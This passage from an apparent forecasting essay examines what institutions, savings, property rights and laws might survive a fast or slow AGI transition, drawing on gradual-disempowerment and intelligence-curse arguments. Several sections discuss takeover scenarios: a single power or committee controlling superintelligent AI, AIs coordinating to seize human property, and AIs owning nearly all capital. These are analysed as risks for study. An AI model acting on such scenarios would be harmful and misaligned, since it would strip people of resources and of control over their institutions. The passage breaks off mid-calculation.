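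AGI with capable robots could also remove the protection that cochineal growers had. Their skill was safe because French and British spies failed to move the insects elsewhere and the Spanish couldn't produce cochineal on plantations. AGI could presumably learn to do most such jobs. Some human customs might still survive because whoever holds power is indifferent to them, but the land, energy and materials that people own would be harder to ignore.

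The Spanish conquests transferred power within a few years, but farming, crafts and daily life changed over a century or more, which gave native communities time to learn Spanish law and use it. In a fast AI transition, technology and the economy could change almost as quickly as the government, so the conquests are better evidence about what survives a sudden change of ruler than about what would survive such a transition.

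These conquests may be most relevant if a software intelligence explosion is followed by a wait for chips and factories. While the winner still needed human builders and officials, it would have the same reasons the conquerors had to leave local institutions alone. People would also have some chance to bargain, as Tlaxcala did, for terms that might still hold after the winner stopped needing their help.

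## Does a slow transition with many powers preserve existing institutions?

A slow transition with many powers would probably preserve the names and legal forms of most large institutions, and often the people who run them. It is less likely to preserve what those institutions do for ordinary people. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and AI could replace much of that.

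### How a pension can fail without anyone changing it

A country might pay its state pension out of a 12% tax on wages. The pension's name and legal form, the people in charge of it, and its purpose of keeping old people out of poverty can each last without the others.

Suppose wages make up 60% of national income, so the tax raises 7.2% of it. Over twenty years, AI takes over most of the work. National income triples after inflation, but wages fall to 20% of it. The tax now raises only 2.4% of national income, which is as much money as before because income has tripled. Pensioners can still buy what they used to buy if the prices of the things they need have risen no faster than other prices. But if AI companies have bid up the price of land and electricity, many pensioners can no longer pay their rent. The ministry still pays the same pension under the same law, but the pension no longer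 keeps people out of poverty.

| What happens | Name and legal form | People in charge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the law as wages shrink and rents rise. | Kept | Same | Lost |
| Parliament abolishes the pension and taxes AI companies to pay for a new benefit. | Lost | Same | Kept |
| A new regime takes over the pension office and goes on paying. | Kept | Replaced | Kept |

A campaigner who spent years winning a decent pension would count only the last column as success. The form of the Inca labour draft outlived its purpose under Spanish rule.

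### Why slow change might preserve institutions

A slow transition gives Parliament the years it needs to design a new benefit and win support for it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that the transition will be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage involves delays. A model that can pass the bar exam may still invent court cases, so a law firm needs a more reliable product. The firm's lawyers then have to learn to use it, and the firm may have to change how it charges clients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, even if AI's abilities keep growing rapidly.

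Earlier technologies followed this pattern. Factory owners had to redesign their production lines to benefit from electricity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam power in Britain came only after 1830. The IMF (2025) attributes this delay partly to the small initial size of the steam-powered industries and partly to the time it takes to reorganise an economy. Politics can delay adoption even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

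Jobs may also be harder to automate than they look. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He compares AI to the internet, which most office work now uses. The internet ruined some professions but left the great majority of jobs in place.

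If this is right, institutions have time to adapt, and having many powers helps too, because rivals need common rules on trade and borders. But the argument has two weaknesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that improves AI would make little difference, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to it, but that is harder to maintain now that METR has found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's work on its own models. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI learns to improve itself. Still, METR's finding concerns AI's abilities, and faster work at an AI company doesn't make hospitals and courts reorganise faster.

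The other weakness is that extra time helps only institutions that use it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to respond to AI by making society more resilient, for example by protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks. But they concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the US government is bad at this kind of work, after decades of more and more people gaining the power to block decisions. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the AI debate support. Vetoes that protect a good law from repeal can also block repairs to it. In the pension example, a deadlocked parliament would leave the law in place but fail to update it, so the law would no longer serve its purpose.

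### Gradual disempowerment

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The important difference may be that institutions stop depending on people's work and consent, so people lose influence step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this process, which doesn't require a coup or an AI that wants power.

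Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI might eventually do nearly all tasks.

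Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Most people get the money they spend from work, so if AI does the work, they lose that income and companies have less reason to make what people want. Dividends or state benefits could replace wages. People might then live very well while having less and less influence over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford necessities. Companies, banks and stock exchanges could keep operating in either case.

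Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped persuade rulers to extend schooling and political rights. AI could reduce this need by generating revenue and doing the work of officials and police. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. The state could also use AI to predict protests and stop them early. A legislature might keep its members and voting rules while voters had little influence over the government.

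**Cultures.** Customs and beliefs have needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it. AI that creates and spreads culture by itself would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Conversations that people shared became training data, and users could later get similar behaviour from other companies' models. Human culture might still flourish in some ways. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

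Problems in one area can spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against rules that would protect them. Solutions can backfire too. The new benefit in the pension example keeps old people out of poverty for now, but it also makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on their families' taxes and so has less reason to keep paying.

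Competition between powers adds to the pressure to replace people with AI. A state that insists on human officers and administrators may fall behind one that doesn't, just as a company that checks every AI decision may lose business to one that checks few. So having many powers could protect trade agreements while speeding up the loss of citizens' influence within each country.

The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress. If AI stalled while employers still needed people for a third of the work, those people could strike, and governments would still want their taxes. Citizens could also use the power they have now to protect themselves, for instance by requiring human judges or giving everyone a share in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this will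 be enough, because those who resist automation will tend to lose out to those who don't. They give good reasons to think that institutions will lose one of their main supports, but they can't show that voting and law would fail without it, since nobody has observed a state that doesn't need people.

### The intelligence curse

The nearest comparison may be a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich countries to do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies.

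A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from healthy, educated citizens because they earn more, but it would benefit much less if its revenue came from AI. Drago expects companies and governments that replace their workers with AI to stop investing in education, jobs and welfare, because they would no longer get a return.

One chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's power structures might also become permanent, because people without capital could no longer work their way up. The people in charge would then be more secure than they are now, even though the public services they run would be less secure.

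The evidence from oil states doesn't settle how likely this is, partly because researchers mean different things by a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some mean resources make governments less democratic, some that they help existing autocracies survive, and others that they make governments more stable in general. A democracy about to receive AI revenue should worry if such revenue makes governments less democratic, but might become more secure if it makes governments more stable in general.

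Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has used the revenue to support generous public services. That is some reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI revenue arrives. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and serve in its army. With advanced AI and robots it might not need them, so its success with oil is limited evidence that it would escape the intelligence curse.

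### What economic models take for granted

Economists have built models of life after AGI that seem to show people keeping jobs, savings or both. In February 2026 Jan Kulveit argued that most of these models are irrelevant or misleading because they assume the basic structure of today's economy will continue.

Every economic model simplifies the world, and Kulveit thinks the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Most models take property rights as given, but in practice, owning something often means that a database records you as the owner and a state is willing to enforce that record. Models also tend to assume that only people consume things and that AI won't change what people want. A very capable AI might be able to change an adult's preferences about as easily as parents change a five-year-old's.

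Some economists expect people to keep useful work because of comparative advantage, but even if the theory is true, that work may not pay enough to live on. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. But if the surgeon could make a copy of herself for a dollar a day, she would have the copy do the typing, and the secretary could then charge no more than a dollar a day.

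Kulveit also calculates that if a model relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.6%. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the assumptions are related. For example, a state that still enforces property rights is also more likely to protect its citizens from manipulation. Some wrong assumptions would also change a model's results only slightly.

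One economist who works on AGI agreed with the criticism and added that serious papers on transformative AI are very hard to publish because journals prefer papers that make small changes to familiar models. A more critical commenter asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail, and noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling share of income for workers seem to hold even if AI systems become consumers. Kulveit pointed to a paper by Daron Acemoglu, which predicts small effects from AI, and an essay by Philip Trammell on capital in the 22nd century. The commenter answered that the objections to Trammell were mostly that AI might escape human control or that law, markets or democracy might break down.

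This is a reasonable defence of a model that forecasts growth or wages. But a model that assumes working courts and markets can't be evidence that these institutions will last, because it only shows what would follow if they did.

### What adoption and wages can show

Access to AI has spread much faster than heavy use of it. Narayanan cites 2024 figures showing that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That was enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. According to AI as Normal Technology, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, on any given day almost a year after OpenAI released the first ones.

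AI has improved so much since then that these numbers are a poor guide to how much people use it now. They do show why a count of users, or of businesses that have adopted AI, can overstate its effect. Such counts also group companies whose accountants use AI, which still need people, with companies that have replaced their accountants with AI, which may not.

Employment and wages bear more directly on the question. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were growing even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. This fits their view of AI as a normal technology, but it also fits the early stages of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more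 tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Both sides would expect wages to rise at this point, so rising wages are weak evidence for either view.

Labour's share of national income is a more direct measure of how much the economy pays people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track it, along with a separate share for AI. A long and steep fall in labour's share would support their account of the economy. A fall of a few points would be harder to interpret, because it could result from an investment boom or from higher profits in industries that use little AI. Statistical series define pay differently, so only changes within one series are informative. Even a large fall wouldn't show that people had lost control of their government, because people who no longer earn wages can still vote.

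### Which countries keep their place?

Many countries could fall far behind without losing a war or changing their government, according to a growth model from Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). This casts doubt on another assumption of the common view, that today's powers will still be powers after a slow transition.

Under the model's assumptions, AI and robots take 15 years to automate the leading economies, which then grow at 18% a year. Developing countries go through the same process 10 years later, partly because automation saves less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer $15,000 if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs about $2,000, the same robot would lose the employer about $48,000.

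After 25 years, average incomes in the developing world are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Most of this gap follows from simple arithmetic. A country that starts at once has 15 years of takeoff and then 10 years of growth at 18%, while a country that starts late has 10 years of ordinary growth and then the same 15 years of takeoff. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, the first country ends up about 4.3 times as rich as the second. Incomes in the late country still rise, but its economy becomes much smaller relative to the leaders'.

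These results depend on the model's assumptions. Many economists expect AI to add just tenths of a percentage point to growth, in which case a ten-year delay would hardly matter. If robots turn out to be much less capable than AI software, developing countries could specialise in physical work, which would make the model's main conclusion much weaker. On the other hand, a fixed delay may be too optimistic, because poor countries can keep falling further behind. Britain was about five times as rich as Mali per person in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich now. The model also assumes functioning states and markets, as Kulveit complains, and it measures average income, not how income is distributed within a country.

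What happens after the 25-year delay matters as much as the delay itself. Coefficient Giving describes four possible futures. In one, growth stays high everywhere and the gap between countries becomes permanent. In two others the gap closes, either because the leading countries slow down or because poorer countries grow faster. In the fourth, growth keeps accelerating, and the leading countries may be able to set the rules for everyone else. A transition that began with many powers could then end with very few, even though it took decades and every country kept its parliament and its seat at the United Nations.

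## Does wealth saved before the transition keep its value?

Savings would probably buy more after the transition if someone with power still enforced property rights. But a saver could end up with a much smaller share of the world's wealth, because new kinds of assets may grow faster than the ones she owns. Rival powers have some reason to keep honouring property claims, whereas a single winner could cancel any it disliked.

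### Growing richer while falling behind

Suppose the donor's index fund earns 20% a year after inflation for ten years, while the world's total wealth grows by 30% a year. Her million dollars becomes $6.2 million. But the world is now almost 14 times as rich, so her share of its wealth has fallen to about 45% of what it was. The general formula for her expected share is

starting share × ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))^*T* × *p*

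where *r* is her yearly return after taxes and spending, *g* is the yearly growth of the world's wealth, *T* is the number of years, and *p* is the chance that someone still honours her claim at the end. If *p* is 60%, her expected share falls to 27% of its starting level. She would need to earn about 37% a year to keep it from falling at all.

How much the saver's share of total wealth matters depends on what she wants the money for. A sixfold gain is excellent if she wants to live well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But if she wants to influence the future, she may be bidding against everyone else, and then her share matters more.

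The speed of the transition doesn't directly affect this result. If her fund grew sixfold and the world's wealth grew 14-fold in one year, her share would fall just as far. But a fast transition gives her less time to move her money into whatever is growing, and a slow one exposes her claim to more years of political risk.

### Why AI could make capital matter more

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that money will still matter after AGI, contrary to what people who expect AGI often say. The essay later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, as well as the money to pay for them.

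Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. Talented people are rare and hard for investors to recognise, and the best often care more about their work than their pay. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could afford the chips could run copies of the best AI researcher. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding any human founders.

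For this reason, *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's advantages could become permanent. L Rudolf L also doubts that governments will redistribute much wealth. According to *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that the essay relies on, large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. Money would last unless one AI planned the whole economy, because even a very rich world has to allocate scarce things, and traders need prices to do so.

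L Rudolf L argues that if human effort is about to lose its power to change the world, now is the best time to use it, and so doesn't advise readers to spend the remaining years building up savings.

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the economics behind this fear in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a war interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI and robots.

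On their account, Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been complements. A workshop with a hundred carpenters and two hundred hammers gains little from another hundred hammers. If doubling the number of machines cuts the income from each machine by more than half, the owners as a group earn less. Wages rise because each worker has more equipment. Saving by the rich therefore tended to limit inequality, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20% and 40%.

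Capital becomes a substitute for labour once it can do the work without people. If doubling the number of robots cuts the income from each by only 10%, their owners' total income rises by 80%. As the robots multiply, the owners' share of all income approaches 100%, and nothing pushes wages back up.

Small differences between owners then compound. If two heirs each have $1 million and earn 30% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half of each year's return, the first will be 3.4 times as rich as the second after ten years and almost 12 times as rich after twenty. The second heir can't catch up by working. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with people who start out rich, save nearly all their income, take roughly the right amount of risk, and find ways to stop their heirs from spending the fortune.

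This depends on AI replacing nearly all labour. The economist Alex Imas told Patel in a 2026 interview that people may still pay extra for a human doctor or tutor, which could keep wages at a substantial share of income. Imas added that economists lack the data to say how strong this preference is.

### When new assets displace old ones

Before the Industrial Revolution, small classes of landowners held most of the wealth in many societies and controlled their politics. They were well placed to buy the factories and railways that came next, yet within a century or two they had lost most of their relative power. Much of the growth went to new firms, some of which started with very little money, and knowing how to judge a farm didn't necessarily help landowners choose which cotton mills to invest in.

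The same thing could happen to people who own today's assets. Suppose that each time the leading industries change, the founders of the new ones capture 20% of the world's wealth. After five such changes, the original owners hold only 33%. Those changes might take 150 years in ordinary times but only a few years in a fast transition. Jan Kulveit, replying to Trammell and Patel, expects humans' share of capital to fall to roughly zero in this way, because AI systems will understand the new kinds of capital better than human investors do.

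Savers today can buy index funds, which the landowners could not. In the interview, Patel suggested that the Rockefellers might be trillionaires if they could have bought a slice of the whole economy a century ago. But ordinary index funds hold only publicly listed companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and AI start-ups may do much of their growing before the public can buy shares. Trammell was less worried because most of the market is still public and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

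Imas compared electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where the platforms' owners kept much of the profit. If AI turns out like electricity, every successful company will use it and a broad fund will capture most of the gains. It would then matter little if rivals needed a few months to copy the best models. If AI turns out like social media, a saver who doesn't own the right few companies will fall behind.

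### Who would honour the claims?

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds some of the assumptions absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that property rights will be secure, which Kulveit also criticized in economic models, and that humans will still own most capital and make sensible decisions about it. Mowshowitz thinks that voters would redistribute a great deal of extreme wealth if they kept control, and that if they lost it, whoever had control would decide what everyone else could keep.

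A democracy might find high taxes on capital easier to justify after the transition, because it would no longer need to reward hard work and voters may feel little sympathy for rich people who live forever and have no jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, considers such taxes fairly likely. Even with a tax of only 2% of her wealth each year, an owner whose investments otherwise keep pace with the world's wealth would have 82% of her original share after ten years and 36% after fifty.

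But owners can move new investment abroad, and faster growth lets them shift their capital sooner. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year and invests all her profits in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after nearly a decade. If she earns 100%, this takes less than a year. Rival states would therefore find it hard to tax capital heavily unless they cooperated. A world government wouldn't face this competition, so a saver might lose more to lawful taxes under one power than under several.

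A single ruler could also take the assets, as past conquerors often did with the richest estates. In the comments on *on owning galaxies*, one writer argues that money might survive anyway. On this view, AI would keep following the published rules of the company that made it, and no one could easily replace those rules in secret. The officials and executives in charge would be rich and have a stake in the current order, and a fast transition would leave too little time to organise a revolution.

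Another commenter replied that new elites often overthrow old ones when technology changes, as industrialists did with aristocrats. A small committee that controlled superintelligent AI might have no use for shareholders. The first writer answered that such a committee would need help from existing leaders, some of whom might be the largest shareholders. This is a reason to expect the committee to protect its members' fortunes, but a weaker reason to expect it to protect the donor's index fund. Still, one property system for everybody may be simpler to run than two.

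### Why AI systems might respect property

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks AI systems could have selfish reasons to leave human property alone. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private individuals, companies and the state own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing. He also points to Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce and the economy collapsed. Russia was also in a civil war, so we can't tell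 from the collapse how much damage the seizures did by themselves.

One objection is that AIs could respect property rights in general but make an exception for humans. In his podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan pointed out that confiscating Alaska would frighten other productive people, whereas humans in this future would produce nothing. AIs might therefore decide that anyone who still does useful work is safe. Assadi answered that today's useful AIs will themselves become obsolete, so an AI that expects better models to replace it would want a rule that protects owners who no longer work.

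This answer is weaker if AIs can keep upgrading themselves, as Filan suggested, because then they don't have to fear becoming obsolete. AIs might also coordinate so well that they could rob humans without alarming one another. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than people but not perfectly, since even very intelligent parties can hide information or break promises.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, because it would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5–10%, compared with Forethought's rough estimate of 50%. The argument is therefore strongest if the transition is slow and involves many AI systems that have spent years using human banks, courts and contracts.

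Property rights for AIs would raise *p*, the chance in the share formula that someone honours a claim, but they would also create a new class of owners who may invest better than people do. Mowshowitz expects AIs with property rights to end up owning nearly all capital. A human could then keep all her savings and become far richer while her share of all capital shrank towards zero.

### Cash, land, AI shares and broad funds

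Whether wealth keeps its value depends on the kind of asset as well as the kind of transition. Nobody has data on any of these cases, so the entries in the table are rough judgements based on the arguments above.

| | Fast, one power | Fast, several powers | Slow, one power | Slow, several powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash and bonds** | The winner decides what they are worth. | They stay valid at home but soon lose most of their share. | They lose share every year. | They lose share every year. |
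| **Land** | The winner can take whatever it needs. | States may seize sites for factories and power stations. | It may become scarce, but the ruler can easily tax it. | It may become scarce, though perhaps only after decades. |
| **AI company shares** | They could bring a huge gain in the winning company if its shareholders still count, and little elsewhere. | They could rise sharply unless governments take over the companies. | They may do well until the ruler regulates or taxes the companies. | They are risky, because rivals can catch up. |
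| **Broad funds** | Most of the companies may be obsolete, and the winner may ignore shareholders. | Shares at home are fairly safe, but rival states may seize foreign ones. | They do well if the ruler governs by law. | They have the best prospects if they keep adding new companies. |

Cash does badly in almost every scenario because it pays a fixed return while everything else grows. If it earns 4% interest while the world's wealth grows by 30% a year, a saver's share of that wealth falls to 11% of its original size after ten years. Cash is still useful to anyone who may need to buy something quickly, and it could buy a great deal if AI makes most goods cheap.

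Land is harder to judge, because its price depends on what people want it for. Most of a house's value comes from the building and its closeness to jobs, and both may be worth little after the transition. For the price of a typical American house, someone could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become valuable if AI companies covered the country in solar panels and factories. But natural resources now account for only about 5% of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel think this share could stay low for a long time.

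Shares in AI companies offer the largest possible gains, but picking the right companies is difficult. Astral Codex Ten notes that IBM didn't capture most of the profits from computers, nor did Yahoo capture most of those from the internet. Nvidia might do well at first, but it mainly designs chips, and a superintelligent AI could do that too. The blog argues for index funds because the potential gains are so large that it would be silly to miss them by trying to pick the winners.

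Whether anyone honours a claim seems to depend more on the number of powers than on the speed of the transition. Speed matters more for whether an asset keeps up with the rest of the economy. For example, the donor's fund might do better in a slow transition under one lawful government than in a fast one with several powers, where she might own the wrong companies and have no time to switch.

### Should philanthropists save for the transition?

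A philanthropist might do more good by waiting to give if AI investments are about to soar in value. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast conversation, MacAskill and Davidson argue that markets haven't priced in transformative AI, so donors who take it seriously should expect their money to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold. They suggest spending most of it during the intelligence explosion, when donors could hire millions of AI researchers instead of struggling to recruit human ones, and direct them to neglected problems such as defending against engineered diseases.

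MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks the share should be more like 30–50%, mainly because other donors own AI shares too. Suppose a gift of $1 billion would be half of all funding this year. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, she can give $10 billion. But new donors who could have given $100 billion a year will then be giving $1 trillion, so her gift will be about 1% of the total.

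The investment returns cancel out in this example. Her share falls because new donors start giving, so the objection depends on how much they give and how soon. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put the charitable assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion and thought spending of around 10% a year, or $40 billion, was plausible. The political theorist Rob Reich warned that rich donors have usually given only 1–1.5% a year, which would be $4–6 billion. If new donors gave $5 billion a year, a $1 billion gift would still be a sixth of the combined total.

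Carol N's example also assumes that the good a gift does depends on its share of all funding. This is reasonable for a donor trying to win an argument or shape a new field, but less so for vaccines, because ten times as much money can protect ten times as many people if the price stays the same and enough people still need them.

According to a comment under Carol N's post, Mowshowitz considers waiting a serious mistake because, after an intelligence explosion, either things will have gone so badly that money can't help, or they will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N attributes the disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value. If so, donors will still be able to influence a great deal after the immediate danger has passed.

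A donor who waits may also change her mind. If she has a 5% chance each year of losing interest in giving, she has only a 60% chance of still wanting to give after ten years. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could irrevocably hand their money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This protects the money from the donor changing her mind, but the foundation must also survive the transition.

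Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that large donors run out of good projects sooner. MacAskill thinks the best opportunities available now might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so a donor with $1 million can spend it all well at once, while one with $10 billion can't.

Some of the benefits of giving now also take time to arrive. New organisations have to work out what to do and win people's trust, and donors have to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill worries that his argument would fail if learning to give well on a large scale takes years of practice that no amount of AI thinking can shorten. A fast transition would make this problem worse, because a donor who had waited would have little time to learn.

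### How governments could create new claims

People without savings may get a share of the wealth from AI only if someone gives it to them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income. From least control to most, they are:

- philanthropy, in which owners choose to support everyone else
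- universal basic income, in which the state pays everyone cash
- sovereign wealth funds, in which the state owns shares and uses the dividends for its citizens
- universal basic capital, in which each citizen owns shares
- universal basic capital with kill switches, in which each citizen can also shut down some of the machines

A claim probably lasts longer if it gives its holder more control. A basic income continues only while the government chooses to pay it, and the government may no longer need its citizens' work. Shareholders still receive dividends if a company moves abroad, and they can vote on how it behaves. A kill switch for vital equipment would give people something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho mention it mainly as an extreme example, and they point out the immense risks of building ways to destroy such equipment.

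They also warn against too much pessimism about cash payments. Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly, and nothing requires this to stop. Ownership also has difficulties. In the interview with Patel, Imas favoured it over dependence on elected officials but noted that governments would have to choose which shares to hand out. If they chose Anthropic and a robotics company later took over the market, citizens could end up with very little.

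Governments of countries that make neither AI models nor chips can also give their people a claim on the global economy. Trammell thinks these governments should start buying into it now, through a sovereign wealth fund or by helping citizens buy shares. This would work best if the transition involved several powers that respected foreign owners. If one country won and stopped honouring foreigners' shares, these investments would be worth little.

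Most of these plans mean higher taxes for people who already have savings. Suppose the donor has $1 million in a country where the average person has $500,000, and the government takes 30% of everyone's wealth and divides it equally. The donor loses $300,000 and receives $150,000, which leaves her with $850,000. Someone who had saved nothing now has $150,000. The tax partly resets wealth, but the donor still has almost six times as much as the person who didn't save.

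## Which laws, agreements and oversight bodies keep their force?

A law or treaty keeps its force if someone can still penalize the most powerful actor for breaking it. Most of the AI rules under debate in late 2026 could be enforced this way in a slow transition with several powers, but few could in a fast one with a single winner. Many would also take effect too late to influence a fast transition. The opposite danger is that a bad rule may last long after everyone has stopped wanting it.

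### Why some rules can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) think it is a mistake to put off many questions about power in the expectation that superintelligent AI will answer them. They accept waiting for AI on some other problems, such as finding new drugs, because searching by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster.

Some of these questions come up before any AI can help with them. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. Nobody could then ask a later, better AI to restore the old balance of power, because the group would control that AI too.

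In other cases, the chance to solve a problem comes well before the problem does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so whoever writes the next one may set the rules for the transition. The old agreement hasn't been seriously tested, though, because no country has yet been able to grow rich by mining asteroids.

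New institutions and treaties also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much while people still have to agree to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening in a decade. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI could speed up some diplomacy. For example, two AI delegates could exchange their countries' secrets, reach a deal, and then forget everything except the deal, but a parliament might still need months to approve it.

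### Agreeing to share power before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both might accept, because they would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The winner would no longer have this reason to share.

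Both options give the same share on average, so the argument depends on how much each side dislikes risk. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. A country with a chance *p* of winning should then accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If both rivals put their chances at 50%, each will accept anything over 25%, which leaves half of everything to bargain over. If both are overconfident and put their chances at 80%, each will insist on at least 64%, and no deal is possible. The terms also get worse for the weaker side as the race goes on, because a leader that is 95% sure of winning will want about 90%.

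A more serious problem is that the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might prevent this. Two countries could build the treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could check, or they could hand enforcement to "treaty bots", AI systems that serve neither side. But the deal is easiest to reach early, while either country might still win, and the technology to enforce it comes late. If reliable treaty bots appear a month before one side wins, the countries will hardly have time to use them. A slow transition would probably give them longer.

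Limits on power within a country look more promising, because courts and police already exist to enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But once it becomes clear who could take control, those people will have a strong reason to oppose any restriction.

### What an 18-month delay costs

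The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, shows how much the starting date matters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the strongest of three serious proposals, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they will double five times in that period:

2^(18/3.6) = 2^5 = 32

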